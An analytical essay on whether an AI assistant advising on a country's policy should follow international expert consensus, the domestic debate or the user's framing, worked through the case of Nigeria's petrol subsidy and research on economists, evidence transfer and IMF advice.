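# Whose vantage point an AI assistant should take when advising on a country's policy

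## The question and the three candidate answers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots that run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People ask these assistants what a particular country should do about subsidies, migration, housing or foreign affairs. Any answer comes from a vantage point, meaning the body of opinion and the priorities behind it, and changing the vantage point can change the answer from yes to no. For example, a user might ask whether Nigeria should bring back the petrol subsidy it ended in 2023.

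The assistant could follow international expert consensus, meaning what most specialists across countries, or the bodies that speak for them, agree on. It could follow the domestic debate, meaning the positions that parties, experts, organised groups and the public hold inside the country. Or it could follow the user's framing, meaning the goals, assumptions and wording the user brings. It could also present several of these perspectives side by side. On Nigerian petrol, the expert consensus is a fairly clear no, most of the Nigerian public would say yes, and the user's framing can lead to either answer.

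### The Nigerian petrol subsidy

Nigeria first subsidised fuel in the 1970s, after the oil-price shock of 1973. According to Adekaiyaoja, Nwagbo and Thibos in *Fuel subsidy reform in Nigeria*, private marketers later bought petrol abroad at the world price, sold it at home at a lower price that the government set, and claimed the difference from the state. The claims were easy to exaggerate, and in 2012 a parliamentary investigation found inflated import volumes, duplicate claims and payments for fuel that nobody had delivered. The subsidy cost about $74.4 billion between 2005 and 2021, and $9.7 billion in 2022 alone, more than twice the development aid Nigeria received that year. Governments tried to end it in the 1980s, in 2012 and in 2021–22, but each attempt stalled or collapsed under political pressure.

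President Bola Tinubu announced the end of the subsidy at his inauguration in May 2023. Petrol rose from N185 a litre that year to N1,025 in 2024, while the naira fell from 460 to 1,700 to the dollar, according to Afrobarometer's *Nigerians say country is headed in wrong direction, oppose fuel subsidy removal*. The government unified its exchange rates in the same period, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. At the 2024 rate, N1,025 was about 60 US cents, which would have been about N277 at the old rate. By this rough estimate, which ignores taxes, margins and any support still hidden in the 2024 price, the weaker naira accounts for more of the rise than the end of the subsidy does. Under the old subsidy, though, the state would have absorbed the cost of the naira's fall instead of motorists.

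The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and advises them on their finances, opposes restoring Nigeria's fuel subsidy. Rodrigo Valdés, the head of its fiscal affairs department, took a question about Nigeria at a press briefing on 14 October 2026. He replied, "Protecting people is not the same as protecting the price of fuels," according to allAfrica's *Don't Restore Fuel Subsidy, IMF Tells Govt* (2026). He argued that holding fuel prices down had cost countries between 1 and 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2026, a year of rising energy prices, and that in many places richer households collect most of the benefit. The IMF wants governments to use household data to find the people who need help and support them directly.

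The World Bank took a similar position before Nigeria removed the subsidy. Mohammed Idris, defending the government's policy in allAfrica's *Restoring Fuel Subsidy Will Reverse Nigeria's Economic Gains* (2026), cites the Bank's warning that the subsidy was using up money that could have gone to schools, clinics and roads. NigerianEye's *World Bank told Nigeria to remove petrol subsidy or lose financing* (2026) reports a stronger claim, though it is one politician's recollection in an election season. Babatunde Fashola, a minister under the previous president, said in a television interview in November 2026 that the Bank had told Nigeria it would stop financing the country unless it removed the subsidy.

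Nigeria's government agrees with the IMF. Elumoye and Addeh (2026) reported in *Again, Tinubu Forecloses Fuel Subsidy Return, Says Nigeria Won't Go Back* that the president refused to restore the fuel subsidy. They also reported that the finance minister, Taiwo Oyedele, warned that restoring it could set off capital flight, push the dollar to N3,000 and raise petrol to N5,000 a litre. These are worst-case figures from a campaigning government. The government also claims that removing the subsidy freed N15.8 trillion for public budgets between June 2023 and December 2025.

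Atiku Abubakar, a former vice president and the leading voice for restoring the petrol subsidy, once favoured removing it. "But now that it has been removed, where is the money?" he asked in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Atiku Vows to Restore Petrol Subsidy If Elected President in 2027* (2026). He has since narrowed his plan so that the state would support only petrol from Nigerian refineries, until the industry no longer needed help. Peter Obi, another contender, said in August that removal was necessary but that the government had managed the proceeds badly. allAfrica's *Fuel Subsidy* (2026) presents his position alongside the other two. By October, Onukwue's *Fuel subsidy becomes Nigerian election battleground* (2026) reported that Tinubu's main challengers said they would restore the subsidy.

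The unions want cheaper petrol, which is not quite the same demand. On 8 October 2026 the Nigeria Labour Congress gave the government two weeks to return the price to its 2024 level and start talks on a new minimum wage, according to allAfrica's *Labour Gives Govt Two-Week Ultimatum to Revert Petrol Price to 2024 Level* (2026). The communiqué calls for "measures" and leaves the choice to the government. The Trade Union Congress instead asked for an exchange rate of N800 to the dollar in order to cut fuel prices, a demand that appears among the headlines in This Day's *As Organised Labour Squares Up with FG over Worsening Living Conditions* (2026). Given the arithmetic above, it is reasonable to focus on the exchange rate, whether or not the government should fix it by decree.

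Nigerian economists disagree about removing the subsidy, though less sharply than the politicians do. Aliyu, Musbau and Clement (2026), in *Experts Caution As IMF Offers Fresh Advice On Subsidy*, interviewed two. Muda Yusuf, who runs a pro-business policy centre, called removal a necessary structural reform. Ndubisi Nwokoma, a professor of economics, saw nothing fundamentally wrong with removal but said it was not compulsory, and he faulted the IMF for caring too little about what the government then did with the money.

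The public is much less divided, and two polls show wide margins for restoring the subsidy. Afrobarometer's *Majorities of Nigerians oppose removal of fuel subsidies* (2025), which predates the present campaign, reports that 85 per cent disapproved of the removal. It also reports that 58 per cent wanted the subsidy back even if that meant cutting spending such as health or education, while 35 per cent disagreed. Orji's *SBM Survey* (September 2026) reports a newer poll by the research firm SBM Intelligence, which found 67.4 per cent for restoring the subsidy and 19.2 per cent against. The newer poll deserves less weight. According to The Guardian Nigeria's *Eight in 10 Nigerians dissatisfied, decry insecurity, governance issues*, interviewers for its first wave, in May, questioned 829 people in markets, schools, viewing centres and hotels in eight states and the capital territory. That is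 a thin sample for a country of more than 200 million.

By November 2026 petrol cost more than N1,300 a litre, according to Atiku's campaign video, and the government had offered a 30-day discount at the state oil company's stations. Nigerians vote for a president on 16 January 2027. As of 10 November, it was unclear whether Atiku would be on the ballot. Innocent (2026) reported that day, in *2027*, that a court had annulled his nomination five days earlier and that his party had appealed.

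### Who is asking

Suppose four people ask the same question: should Nigeria bring back the petrol subsidy? A ministry analyst probably has a memo to write and needs options with their costs, the relevant clauses of the petroleum law and an idea of what relief the state could deliver by January. A union organiser already believes the price must fall and wants to know which demand would achieve it. A student in Lagos may be writing an essay or deciding how to vote, and pays bus fares that rise with petrol prices. A foreign investor who holds naira bonds may not want a recommendation at all. To such an investor, "should" often means "will", and a useful answer covers the election, the court case and the currency.

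The sentence doesn't show any of this. An assistant that responds to all four people as if they were the student will bore the analyst and fail to answer the investor's question.

People in government put such questions to chatbots. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion, asking, for instance, what others had done and whether Sweden should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT, and a spokesman replied that no sensitive information went into it. Earlier that year the magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In one, Kyle asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, a question about one country's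 economy that could easily lead to policy advice.

Governments probably use AI assistants more for clerical work than for advice. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (May 2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues expect US agencies to use them to summarise long documents, compare proposals, review public comments and help staff through complex policy texts. An official who reads only the summary takes on the assistant's view of what mattered in the document, without having asked for advice.

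### Five parts of a policy question

"Should Nigeria bring back the subsidy?" packs together five questions:

1. What does a policy of this kind cause in general?
2. What would it cause in this country, now?
3. Which goals matter most?
4. What do the law and the politics allow?
5. What, then, should the country do?

The sources hardly disagree about the general effects of fuel subsidies. The IMF calls broad subsidies expensive and regressive, meaning better-off households gain more from them. Adekaiyaoja and his co-authors, who write about Nigerian politics, make the same criticisms and add that the schemes are open to abuse. Nwokoma, who criticises the IMF, accepts that removing subsidies can help public finances. The user's framing doesn't matter here, because an organiser's goals don't change who buys the most petrol.

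The effects in Nigeria are less settled. Valdés spoke about many countries, and Nigeria in 2026 has features that a general finding does not cover: a currency that has lost most of its value, new domestic refineries, and a proposal to subsidise those refineries instead of imports. The 2012 frauds involved import claims, so they are only indirectly relevant to Atiku's plan, though a refinery can inflate a claim too. Local knowledge matters a lot here, but the dispute is still about facts, and better data on refinery costs or bus fares would narrow it.

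Data would be much less help in settling which goals matter most. In Nigeria, 58 per cent of people would accept cuts to health or education for the sake of cheap petrol. Some may misjudge the effects, but Adekaiyaoja and colleagues suggest that, in a country with weak services and little social protection, people came to see cheap fuel as their rightful share of the oil wealth. Half-price petrol is also a certain benefit, while better clinics depend on a promise from a government that many of them distrust. Experts in public finance can show what that preference costs, but not that it is wrong. The three vantage points conflict most directly over goals, because the IMF, the Nigerian majority and the investor with naira bonds are each protecting something different.

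Feasibility depends mainly on local facts. The Presidency has challenged Atiku to explain how the plan would be funded and how it would work under the Petroleum Industry Act, and a Nigerian lawyer can say more about the second point than an economist in Washington. The IMF's own alternative, targeted support, is feasible only if Nigeria has reliable household records and a way of paying people. The support must also arrive before the public loses patience, in a country where three earlier attempts at reform failed politically. Feasibility can also depend on foreign lenders. If Fashola is right about the World Bank, its opinion at one point limited what Nigeria could afford to do.

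Disagreements about the other parts lead to disagreement about the recommendation, and in this case most of them are about the goals. Someone could accept every figure the IMF gives and still want the subsidy back. It is also possible to share the public's anger and oppose restoring the subsidy, which was roughly Obi's position in August.

### Where an assistant's default comes from

Most users never say which vantage point they want, so much depends on the assistant's default, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else. A default builds up in layers, possibly without anyone choosing it as a whole.

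The bottom layer is the training text. A model first learns by predicting what comes next in a large collection of documents, and it most readily produces positions that are common there. Most such collections are mainly in English. Atiku made the August pledge in a Hausa-language interview, so a model trained on little Hausa would have learned of it mainly from English-language reports. The text also has a cut-off date. Awogbenle (2026) recalls in *Restoring Petrol Subsidy* that almost all the presidential candidates in 2023, including Atiku, wanted to end the subsidy. A model that does not search the web, and whose training text ends before August 2026, could accurately describe a Nigerian debate that is now out of date.

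Next, developers have human raters compare pairs of answers, and they train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The raters' sense of what sounds balanced or sensible passes into the model, wherever they live. Developers also write rules for political topics, and train or instruct the model to follow them. Finally, the developer or a client business places a system prompt ahead of the conversation, which is a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. A Lagos newspaper and a London bank could run the same model under different system prompts and get different advice about petrol.

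How much each layer contributes is hard to establish from outside. Carvão and colleagues gave several commercial models the same scoring guide and asked them to judge how far 91 AI policies dealt with each of five themes, including national security and civil rights. They then repeated the exercise on 883 more documents. Grok tended to put more than 70 per cent of a bill's weight on a single theme, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy pursued several goals. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved much like Grok, so the developer's country does not explain the split. The researchers could not separate the effects of training text, later training, system prompts and chance variation, and they suspect that all of them contributed. The study tested how models read documents about AI rather than how they advise on what a country should do, but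 it shows that models given the same policy and instructions can differ over what the policy is about.

The default also depends on the user's locale, meaning the country, region and language that the assistant infers or is told. The user may state it, the application may pass along a language setting or a rough location from the network address, or the assistant may have stored a detail from an earlier conversation. Otherwise the assistant has to guess from the wording. Most Americans wouldn't write "petrol", and "FG", the usual Nigerian headline shorthand for the federal government, strongly suggests that the user is Nigerian. Plain English reveals almost nothing about locale, because the student in Lagos and the investor abroad both write it.

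In the Nigerian question, an assistant can confuse the country whose policy is at issue with the country where the user lives. The user names the first but often doesn't mention the second. An investor in London who asks about Nigeria needs Nigerian facts but has no vote there, and a Nigerian student using a VPN that routes through Frankfurt may appear to be in Germany.

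## The case for following international expert consensus

The main argument for answering from international expert consensus is that knowledge of what policies cause builds up across countries, and someone who asks about one country should benefit from all of it. Nigeria, for example, has tried four times to end its petrol subsidy. The oil price, the exchange rate and the president's standing differed each time, so economists can learn little from those attempts about what removing a subsidy does by itself. Dozens of other countries have also cut fuel subsidies, some overnight and some over years, with and without cash payments to poor households. By comparing them, economists can start to separate the effect of higher petrol prices from the effects of other events that year.

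Foreign specialists also have less at stake. The fuel marketers who padded their import claims before 2012 had reason to defend the subsidy, and a presidential candidate also has a stake in the debate. A public-finance economist in Seoul gains nothing whether the subsidy stays or ends. Specialists do have careers and reputations to protect, but those seldom depend on who holds power in Abuja. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a related case for what he called open impartiality, in which a country's deliberations include the views of distant people.

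An assistant that followed international expert consensus would tell a student in Lagos and an investor in London the same thing about who benefits from cheap petrol. A government could not shift the answer by filling its own press with friendly articles. Outsiders could check the answer against a published assessment, whereas an assistant's impression of "the Nigerian debate" is much harder to check. People with poor media at home would gain most. A Swede who wonders whether a housing subsidy works can find several competent analyses within an hour, while someone in a country with one state broadcaster and no independent research institute may have nowhere else to look.

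### Measuring expert consensus

An assistant can follow expert consensus only where somebody has found out what it is, most directly by polling the experts. The Clark Center, part of the University of Chicago's business school, regularly puts policy statements to more than 80 economists, according to its *European Economic Experts Panel*. Each economist votes on the statement and rates their confidence, and the Clark Center shows an individual's vote beside the panel's median. Since September 2022, the statements have used only two words for the size of an effect. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines "substantial" as large enough to matter for the behaviour in question and "measurable" as having a clear direction.

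The wording matters because many of these statements are about effects. One Clark Center statement was that limits on rent increases, in cities such as New York and San Francisco, had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing over three decades. A vote on that statement answers only part of a user's question about whether a city should limit rents. The panels are also less international than an assistant might assume, since the members are all senior academics at elite research universities in the United States and Europe, according to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*.

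The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reviews published studies instead of polling experts. Its volunteer authors respond to tens of thousands of comments from reviewers and governments, and attach a level of confidence to each main finding. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives it unusual authority but also gives governments a chance to soften it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has its guideline panels grade the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of their recommendation. A "conditional" recommendation tells health ministries that the right choice may depend on local costs and preferences, so an assistant that leaves out the word changes the advice.

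IMF country reports come closest to what most users want because each one advises a single government. About every 18 months on average, IMF staff visit a country, talk to its officials and write up their conclusions. But each report gives one institution's judgement. Nobody has polled the world's economists on whether Nigeria should restore its petrol subsidy, so an assistant that reports an "expert consensus" on that question is combining a general finding with the IMF's opinion.

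### How far economists and the public differ

The choice of vantage point matters much more when experts and the public disagree. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the two groups' views on 19 statements about American policy. The experts were the Chicago panel, which then had 41 members. The public's views came from representative samples of about 1,000 households each, surveyed between December 2011 and December 2012. On average, the share who agreed with a statement differed by 35 percentage points between the two groups.

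| Statement, shortened | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% |
| "Buy American" rules raise manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% |
| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% |
| The 2009 stimulus lowered unemployment | 92% | 46% |
| The benefits of the 2009 stimulus will exceed its costs | 53% | 43% |
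| School vouchers would leave most students better off | 51% | 56% |

Political differences explain little of this gap. When Sapienza and Zingales compared the economists only with Democrats who trusted markets, the group whose general outlook was closest to theirs, the gap fell to 30 points. The gap tended to be widest on statements where the economists agreed most with each other, though this pattern is statistically weak because there were only 19 statements.

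Not knowing the experts' view doesn't explain much either. The researchers told a new sample that nearly all economists agreed on three of the statements. Support for the carbon tax rose from 23 to 26 per cent, and belief in the benefits of NAFTA rose from 46 to 51 per cent. Agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55 to 42 per cent.

A better explanation is that a carbon tax looks attractive if the government gives the revenue back, which the economists took for granted and the public doubted. Sapienza and Zingales asked people who preferred car standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to cut their other taxes to match. Only 17 per cent said they would. Asked why not, 51 per cent said they didn't trust the government to return the money, and 14 per cent said they didn't trust experts.

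This evidence is American and more than a decade old, but the Nigerian argument is very similar. Atiku's question, "where is the money?", is about what the state did with the savings, and a Nigerian can ask it while accepting everything the IMF says about fuel subsidies. An assistant that just repeats that economists oppose such subsidies will probably persuade nobody, and it won't have addressed what the user doubts.

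### Whether findings carry over to other countries

The argument from accumulated knowledge assumes that what economists learn in one place holds in another. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, tested this on 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of development programme, from bed nets to microfinance. Someone who knows only the average result of earlier studies will correctly guess whether a similar study elsewhere will find a benefit or a harm 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss, according to Collins's summary of the published paper in *Generalisability*. *The Evidence-to-Policy Pipeline* (Vivalt, 2025) gives about 60 per cent, and adds that the typical error in predicting the size of an effect is two and a half times the average effect.

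Accuracy varied widely around these averages. In a 2019 talk with the same title as the paper, Vivalt put the overall figure at 67 per cent. Predictions of an effect's direction were right at least 90 per cent of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, including bed nets and malaria, and cash payments to families and school enrolment. For microfinance and lessons in personal finance, they were barely better than a coin flip. Where effects were large on average and varied little between studies, predictions were right 98 per cent of the time.

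Chance differences between samples made up only about 9 per cent of the variation in results, so most of it came from real differences in the programmes, the people or the way researchers measured the outcome. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt allowed for the size of the study. Region was less useful for predicting results, since average effects in East Asia, Latin America and South Asia were nearly the same. For an assistant advising on Nigeria, it may therefore be more useful to know that a ministry will run the programme than that the programme is in Africa.

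Vivalt studied programmes, which differ from a national fuel price. The IMF's argument depends on two claims. The first, that richer households buy more petrol, should carry over well between countries because it follows largely from who owns cars. The second is about how much a cash scheme would help poor Nigerians if a Nigerian ministry ran it at short notice, and it is much closer to the findings that carry over badly.

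In *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, Schorfheide and You (2025) grouped studies of similar effects, used some studies in each group to predict the result of another, and counted how often that result fell inside the predicted range. In their model, the estimates in a group scatter around a common average with variance ν + σ². σ is the standard error a study reports, which covers chance variation in its own sample. ν is how much the true effect differs between the studies' populations, so findings transfer perfectly if ν is zero.

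The test covered psychology experiments, trials of microcredit and trials of nudges, which are small changes in how choices are presented. In all three, the ranges were too narrow when ν was zero, and in many groups the true effects differed between studies by much more than the reported standard errors. A tight margin of error therefore describes only the population studied, and an assistant that quotes it for another country will sound more certain than the evidence allows.

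None of this means that the original findings are wrong. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 collections of research results and finds that most statistically significant ones seem to have the right sign. That is reassuring about what studies found in their own settings, but it doesn't show that the results hold elsewhere. Published results also tend to overstate effects. Collins cites a comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, in which nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journal studies, but by 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two American "nudge units". Selective publication accounted for about 70 per cent of the difference. A language model trained on the journals will have learned from the larger estimates.

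Officials already discount foreign evidence steeply. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 government officials and aid staff to choose between pairs of imaginary school programmes. They would accept an estimated effect on enrolment 6.4 percentage points smaller if the evidence came from their own country instead of another region, and 5.4 points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. The later version by Vivalt and colleagues gives 5.8 and 5.0. The estimates are imprecise, but a typical cash-transfer programme raises enrolment by only about 5 points, so the officials were in effect prepared to ignore the whole benefit. That discount seems too steep for cash transfers and enrolment, one of the few cases where the direction of a foreign result is reliable, though it might be about right for microfinance. An assistant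 could help such officials by telling them how reliable foreign results are for the kind of programme they are considering.

Innovations for Poverty Action (2024), which runs trials of this kind, suggests that decision-makers ask what theory lies behind a programme, whether the local conditions that theory requires are present, whether the general lesson about behaviour applies, and whether somebody local can carry out the programme faithfully. With the IMF's alternative for Nigeria, the lesson that poor families with more cash can buy more is hardly in doubt, and the difficulty lies in the household records and the payments.

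### Same principle, different institutions

Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, accepts that some economic principles hold everywhere. In *One Economics, Many Recipes* (2007) he lists secure property rights, incentives that reward production, sound money and a solvent state. He argues that different institutions can satisfy these principles, and his main example is China's reforms after 1978. Farmers kept delivering a quota to the state at a fixed price, but could sell anything beyond it at the market price. This gave them a reason to produce more without depriving cities of the cheap grain they relied on. Local governments owned many of the new rural firms, which protected investment when private owners had little legal protection. A foreign adviser working from a standard list of reforms would have told China to free all prices and privatise.

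Rodrik's argument complicates the Nigerian case. Atiku's plan to support only Nigerian refineries might be a local route to a sensible goal, or the old subsidy under a new name. The general finding about fuel subsidies isn't enough to determine which. Even though the plan is local, an assistant would have to ask what the support is for, who would check the refineries' claims and what would make it end.

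In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock warn that governments that need foreign approval and money often copy the look of effective states. They pass the model law and set up the model agency, but nothing else changes. The book calls this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless snakes that evolved the markings of venomous ones. In Uganda, for example, anti-corruption laws earned nearly full marks from international assessors while corruption scandals continued. The book recommends that reformers start with a problem that local people recognise, try something small and adjust it.

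A chatbot may be especially prone to encouraging mimicry, because its training text contains many best-practice documents and they are easy to summarise. Any government can follow the advice to "establish an independent regulator" on paper within a month. But the criticism that such advice encourages mimicry is about how to reform, and it gives no reason to doubt the IMF's figures on what fuel subsidies cost.

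### The record of the Washington Consensus

In 1989 John Williamson, a British economist in Washington, made the best-known attempt to write down an expert consensus on national policy. He listed ten reforms that he thought Washington's institutions agreed Latin America needed. They included smaller budget deficits, lower trade barriers, privatisation, a competitive exchange rate and a shift of public spending towards health, education and infrastructure. The list became known as the "Washington Consensus", but critics came to use the name for a harsher programme than Williamson's, which had never called for freeing all movements of capital.

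By the early 2000s the results looked poor. William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, showed in *The Lost Decades* (2001) that income per person in the median developing country grew by 2.5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1979 and not at all from 1980 to 1998, although policies had improved by the usual measures. High world interest rates and a debt crisis caused some of the stagnation. But China and Vietnam grew fast while leaving much of the list undone. The World Bank's own review, *Economic Growth in the 1990s* (2005), concluded that no single set of policies suited every country.

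Later studies found better results from reform. Antoni Estevadeordal and Alan Taylor (2013) found that countries that cut tariffs on imported machinery and materials grew about one percentage point a year faster. Kevin and Robin Grier (2021) identified 49 cases of broad, lasting reform between 1970 and 2015, and estimated that income per person was about 16 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Belinda Archibong, Brahima Coulibaly and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala (2021) found that African reformers did badly in the 1980s and 1990s and considerably better after 2000, and that reform worked best alongside policies for the poor. Okonjo-Iweala had experienced the difficulty of reform as Nigeria's finance minister during the failed attempt to end the petrol subsidy in 2012. Easterly returned to the question in 2019 and found more support for reform than he had before, mainly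 because countries had escaped extremes such as very high inflation and badly overvalued currencies.

The favourable estimates count only lasting reforms, which may overstate the benefits, because governments choose when to reform and are more likely to keep going when things are going well. Even so, the evidence no longer supports the blanket verdict that the Washington Consensus failed, though an assistant trained on many essays from 2005 might still repeat it. The advice to avoid ruinous extremes has held up best, while the case for adopting the whole list in any one country remains much weaker.

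### How far the IMF adapts its advice

Critics have long accused the IMF of giving every country the same advice, and joke that its initials stand for "It's Mostly Fiscal". Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2025), in *Reading the Fund*, checked this for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. They extracted the section giving the staff's own views from 3,115 reports on 193 countries, dated 1998 to 2023. Three language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, classified the budget advice in each as tighten, hold steady, loosen or unclear. "Tighten" means cutting spending or raising taxes relative to the year before, leaving aside the ups and downs of the economy. The researchers used the majority classification, or the OpenAI model's when all three differed. They also coded 105 reports by hand, and the models' classifications matched theirs 86 per cent of the time.

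For the current and following year, 72 per cent of reports advised tightening, 16 per cent holding steady and 12 per cent loosening. For the medium term, 93 per cent advised tightening.

The near-term advice responded modestly to circumstances. When an economy's output rose by one percentage point relative to its sustainable level, the chance that the IMF would advise tightening rose by about one percentage point. An extra ten percentage points of public debt relative to GDP raised that chance by about two points. The IMF favoured loosening much more often during the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic, and after 2009 it generally paid more attention to whether an economy was weak.

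The advice adapted least to economic conditions where mistakes would probably do the most harm. The researchers found no reliable link between the state of the economy and the advice in low-income countries, and a much weaker link under IMF lending programmes than in ordinary reports. Both findings could have innocent explanations. Countries that borrow from the IMF are usually short of money at any point in the economic cycle. And for 84 per cent of the observations from low-income countries, the researchers had to estimate the economy's sustainable level with a statistical filter, which would make any real link harder to detect.

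Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek (2026) extended *Reading the Fund* to 5,618 reports going back to 1978, using newer models and more of each report's text. The share advising near-term tightening rose to 83 per cent, and agreement with the human coders rose to over 90 per cent. The added years and the new method may each explain some of the increase. For Jamaica, Malawi and Sri Lanka, among others, the direction of the near-term advice never changed. The 2025 version had found that IMF mission chiefs from universities with a Keynesian tradition, such as Harvard and MIT, responded more to a weak economy than those from free-market departments such as Chicago, but with the larger dataset the two groups hardly differed.

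The classification records only the direction of advice, not its size or quality. A country that overspends every year should be advised to tighten its budget every year. But an assistant that treats IMF reports as the expert view on a poor country's budget will nearly always recommend tightening, and it should be able to say what in that country's situation justifies that recommendation.

### Causes, goals and the experts' own values

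Defenders of expert consensus can answer many of the objections by limiting its authority to what a policy causes and leaving each country to decide what it wants. Economists make this distinction too. In Sapienza and Zingales's survey, 92 per cent of them agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 per cent agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs, which is partly a judgement about what the benefits are worth. Among the public, 46 per cent agreed with the first statement and 43 per cent with the second. An assistant that reported the 92 per cent as support for the stimulus would badly mislead people. The IPCC also makes the distinction, describing its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

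In practice, expert findings are harder to separate from value judgments, because experts have to decide what to measure. The NAFTA statement was about whether Americans were better off "on average". To agree with it, an economist subtracts the losses from the gains, and a factory worker who lost a job to Mexico may reasonably object to that method. In its fiscal advice, the IMF weighs the risk of unemployment now against the risk of a debt crisis later, and economics can inform that trade-off but can't settle it.

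Expert bodies also have owners. The United States holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes at the IMF, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 85 per cent. Nigeria holds about half of one per cent. Amgalan and colleagues review research by political scientists who argue that the main shareholders use international organisations to pursue strategic interests, and other work on how institutional habits and staff members' outlooks shape advice. Their own tests covered only where mission chiefs had trained, so the change in that result is not evidence about shareholders' influence. As a lender, the IMF also wants governments to stay able to repay. That interest often coincides with the borrower's, but it gives the IMF a reason to rank solvency above cheap bus fares.

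Such interests are a poor reason to reject a finding about who buys petrol, which anyone with a household survey can check. They matter more in choosing which true finding to put first. A rich Nigerian household gets more money from a petrol subsidy than a poor one. But the poor household may still lose a larger share of its income when the subsidy ends, because bus fares and food prices rise with the price of petrol. An adviser who wants to save public money will naturally lead with the first point, and a union organiser with the second.

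## The case for following the country's own debate

In a democracy, the choice between saving public money and keeping petrol cheap belongs to the citizens, who will live with the result. If Nigeria brings back its petrol subsidy and its clinics run short of money, the people who go without treatment will be Nigerians, not economists in Washington. An assistant that bases its advice on the Nigerian debate starts from the priorities of the people the policy will affect.

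Those people also know things that a visiting specialist can miss. On 1 January 2012 Nigeria's government ended the subsidy overnight, and petrol rose from N65 a litre to about N140. Ministers promised to spend the savings on roads, buses and maternal health, but few Nigerians believed them. The unions called a general strike, and within about two weeks the government had cut the price to N97. A union organiser who lived through that would ask of any new plan what relief people will get in the first week, which a specialist comparing fuel subsidies across fifty countries could easily forget to ask.

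Advice is also more useful if somebody can act on it. An assistant might tell a ministry analyst that Nigeria should pay every adult an equal share of its oil revenue each month. That may be excellent economic policy, but the analyst can't put it in a memo if no party backs it and no agency could run it by January.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what citizens owe each other when they argue about policy, which he called public reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, its central requirement is that political rules be acceptable, in some sense, to everyone they are meant to govern.

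Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, argues that because free people go on disagreeing about religion and morality, they need political reasons that don't depend on one side's whole view of the truth. His test is reciprocity, which requires people who propose terms to believe that their fellow citizens could reasonably agree to them as equals, without pressure or deception. His example is Michael Servetus, a theologian whom Geneva burned for heresy in 1553. Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted him dead, but he could hardly accept it as fair between equals. If officials and citizens follow this test, the majority's law binds even those who would have preferred another. On this view, a foreign economist can think a country's policy mistaken and still accept that the country had the right to choose it.

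The theory gives only limited support for following the domestic debate. Public reason applies only to judges, officials and candidates, and only when they address constitutional questions or matters of basic justice. Rawls exempts the media and the "background culture", which includes churches, universities and clubs. A chatbot that discusses petrol prices with a student is probably part of that culture too, although a minister who pastes the chatbot's reasoning into a speech does owe citizens reasons they can accept. Rawls also does not defer to popular opinion, so an argument for denying women the vote fails his test however many people support it.

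Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, extends toleration from citizens to countries. Just as citizens should respect each other's faiths, a liberal society should respect societies that organise themselves differently, provided they are peaceful, have legal systems that their own people see as legitimate, and honour basic human rights. When he expanded the essay into a book, he added an example of two countries that start out equally rich. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as wealthy. He uses the example to argue that the first country owes the second nothing, but it also shows that a poorer country hasn't necessarily chosen badly. He opposes paying other countries to become more liberal, and observes that the IMF often attached political conditions of that kind to its loans.

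Some critics object that this much toleration lets governments oppress their own people. *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples* replies that a state can use its power to limit differences without using it oppressively. Either way, an assistant needs some assurance that a country's debate is free before treating it as the citizens' own. Where the state censors discussion, the argument from self-government is much weaker.

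### Criticism from inside a society

An assistant that followed the domestic debate could still criticize the society. In *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, the political theorist Walzer (1985) argues that a society's sharpest critics usually argue from within it. He describes a "connected critic", who argues with fellow citizens, appeals to principles they already hold, and wants their common enterprise to succeed. He contrasts this figure with a critic who resembles an imperial judge in a colony, wishing the natives well but measuring their customs against principles from elsewhere. The judge may even be a native who studied in Paris or Oxford and would rather have stayed there. The connected critic has to stand back from the powerful but not from the society as a whole, a distance Walzer says is "measured in inches".

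One of Walzer's examples is John Locke's case for religious toleration, which Locke wrote in exile in Holland in the 1680s. It broke with centuries of persecution, but its crucial argument was one that English Protestants already accepted, that only sincere faith can save a soul. If so, a government that forces people into church saves nobody. Walzer contrasts Locke with the Bolsheviks, who brought back to Russia a theory with no Russian roots, made no serious effort to connect it to what Russians valued, and ended up imposing it by force. Walzer thinks disconnected criticism tends towards manipulation and compulsion, because people who can't persuade others on shared ground look for other means.

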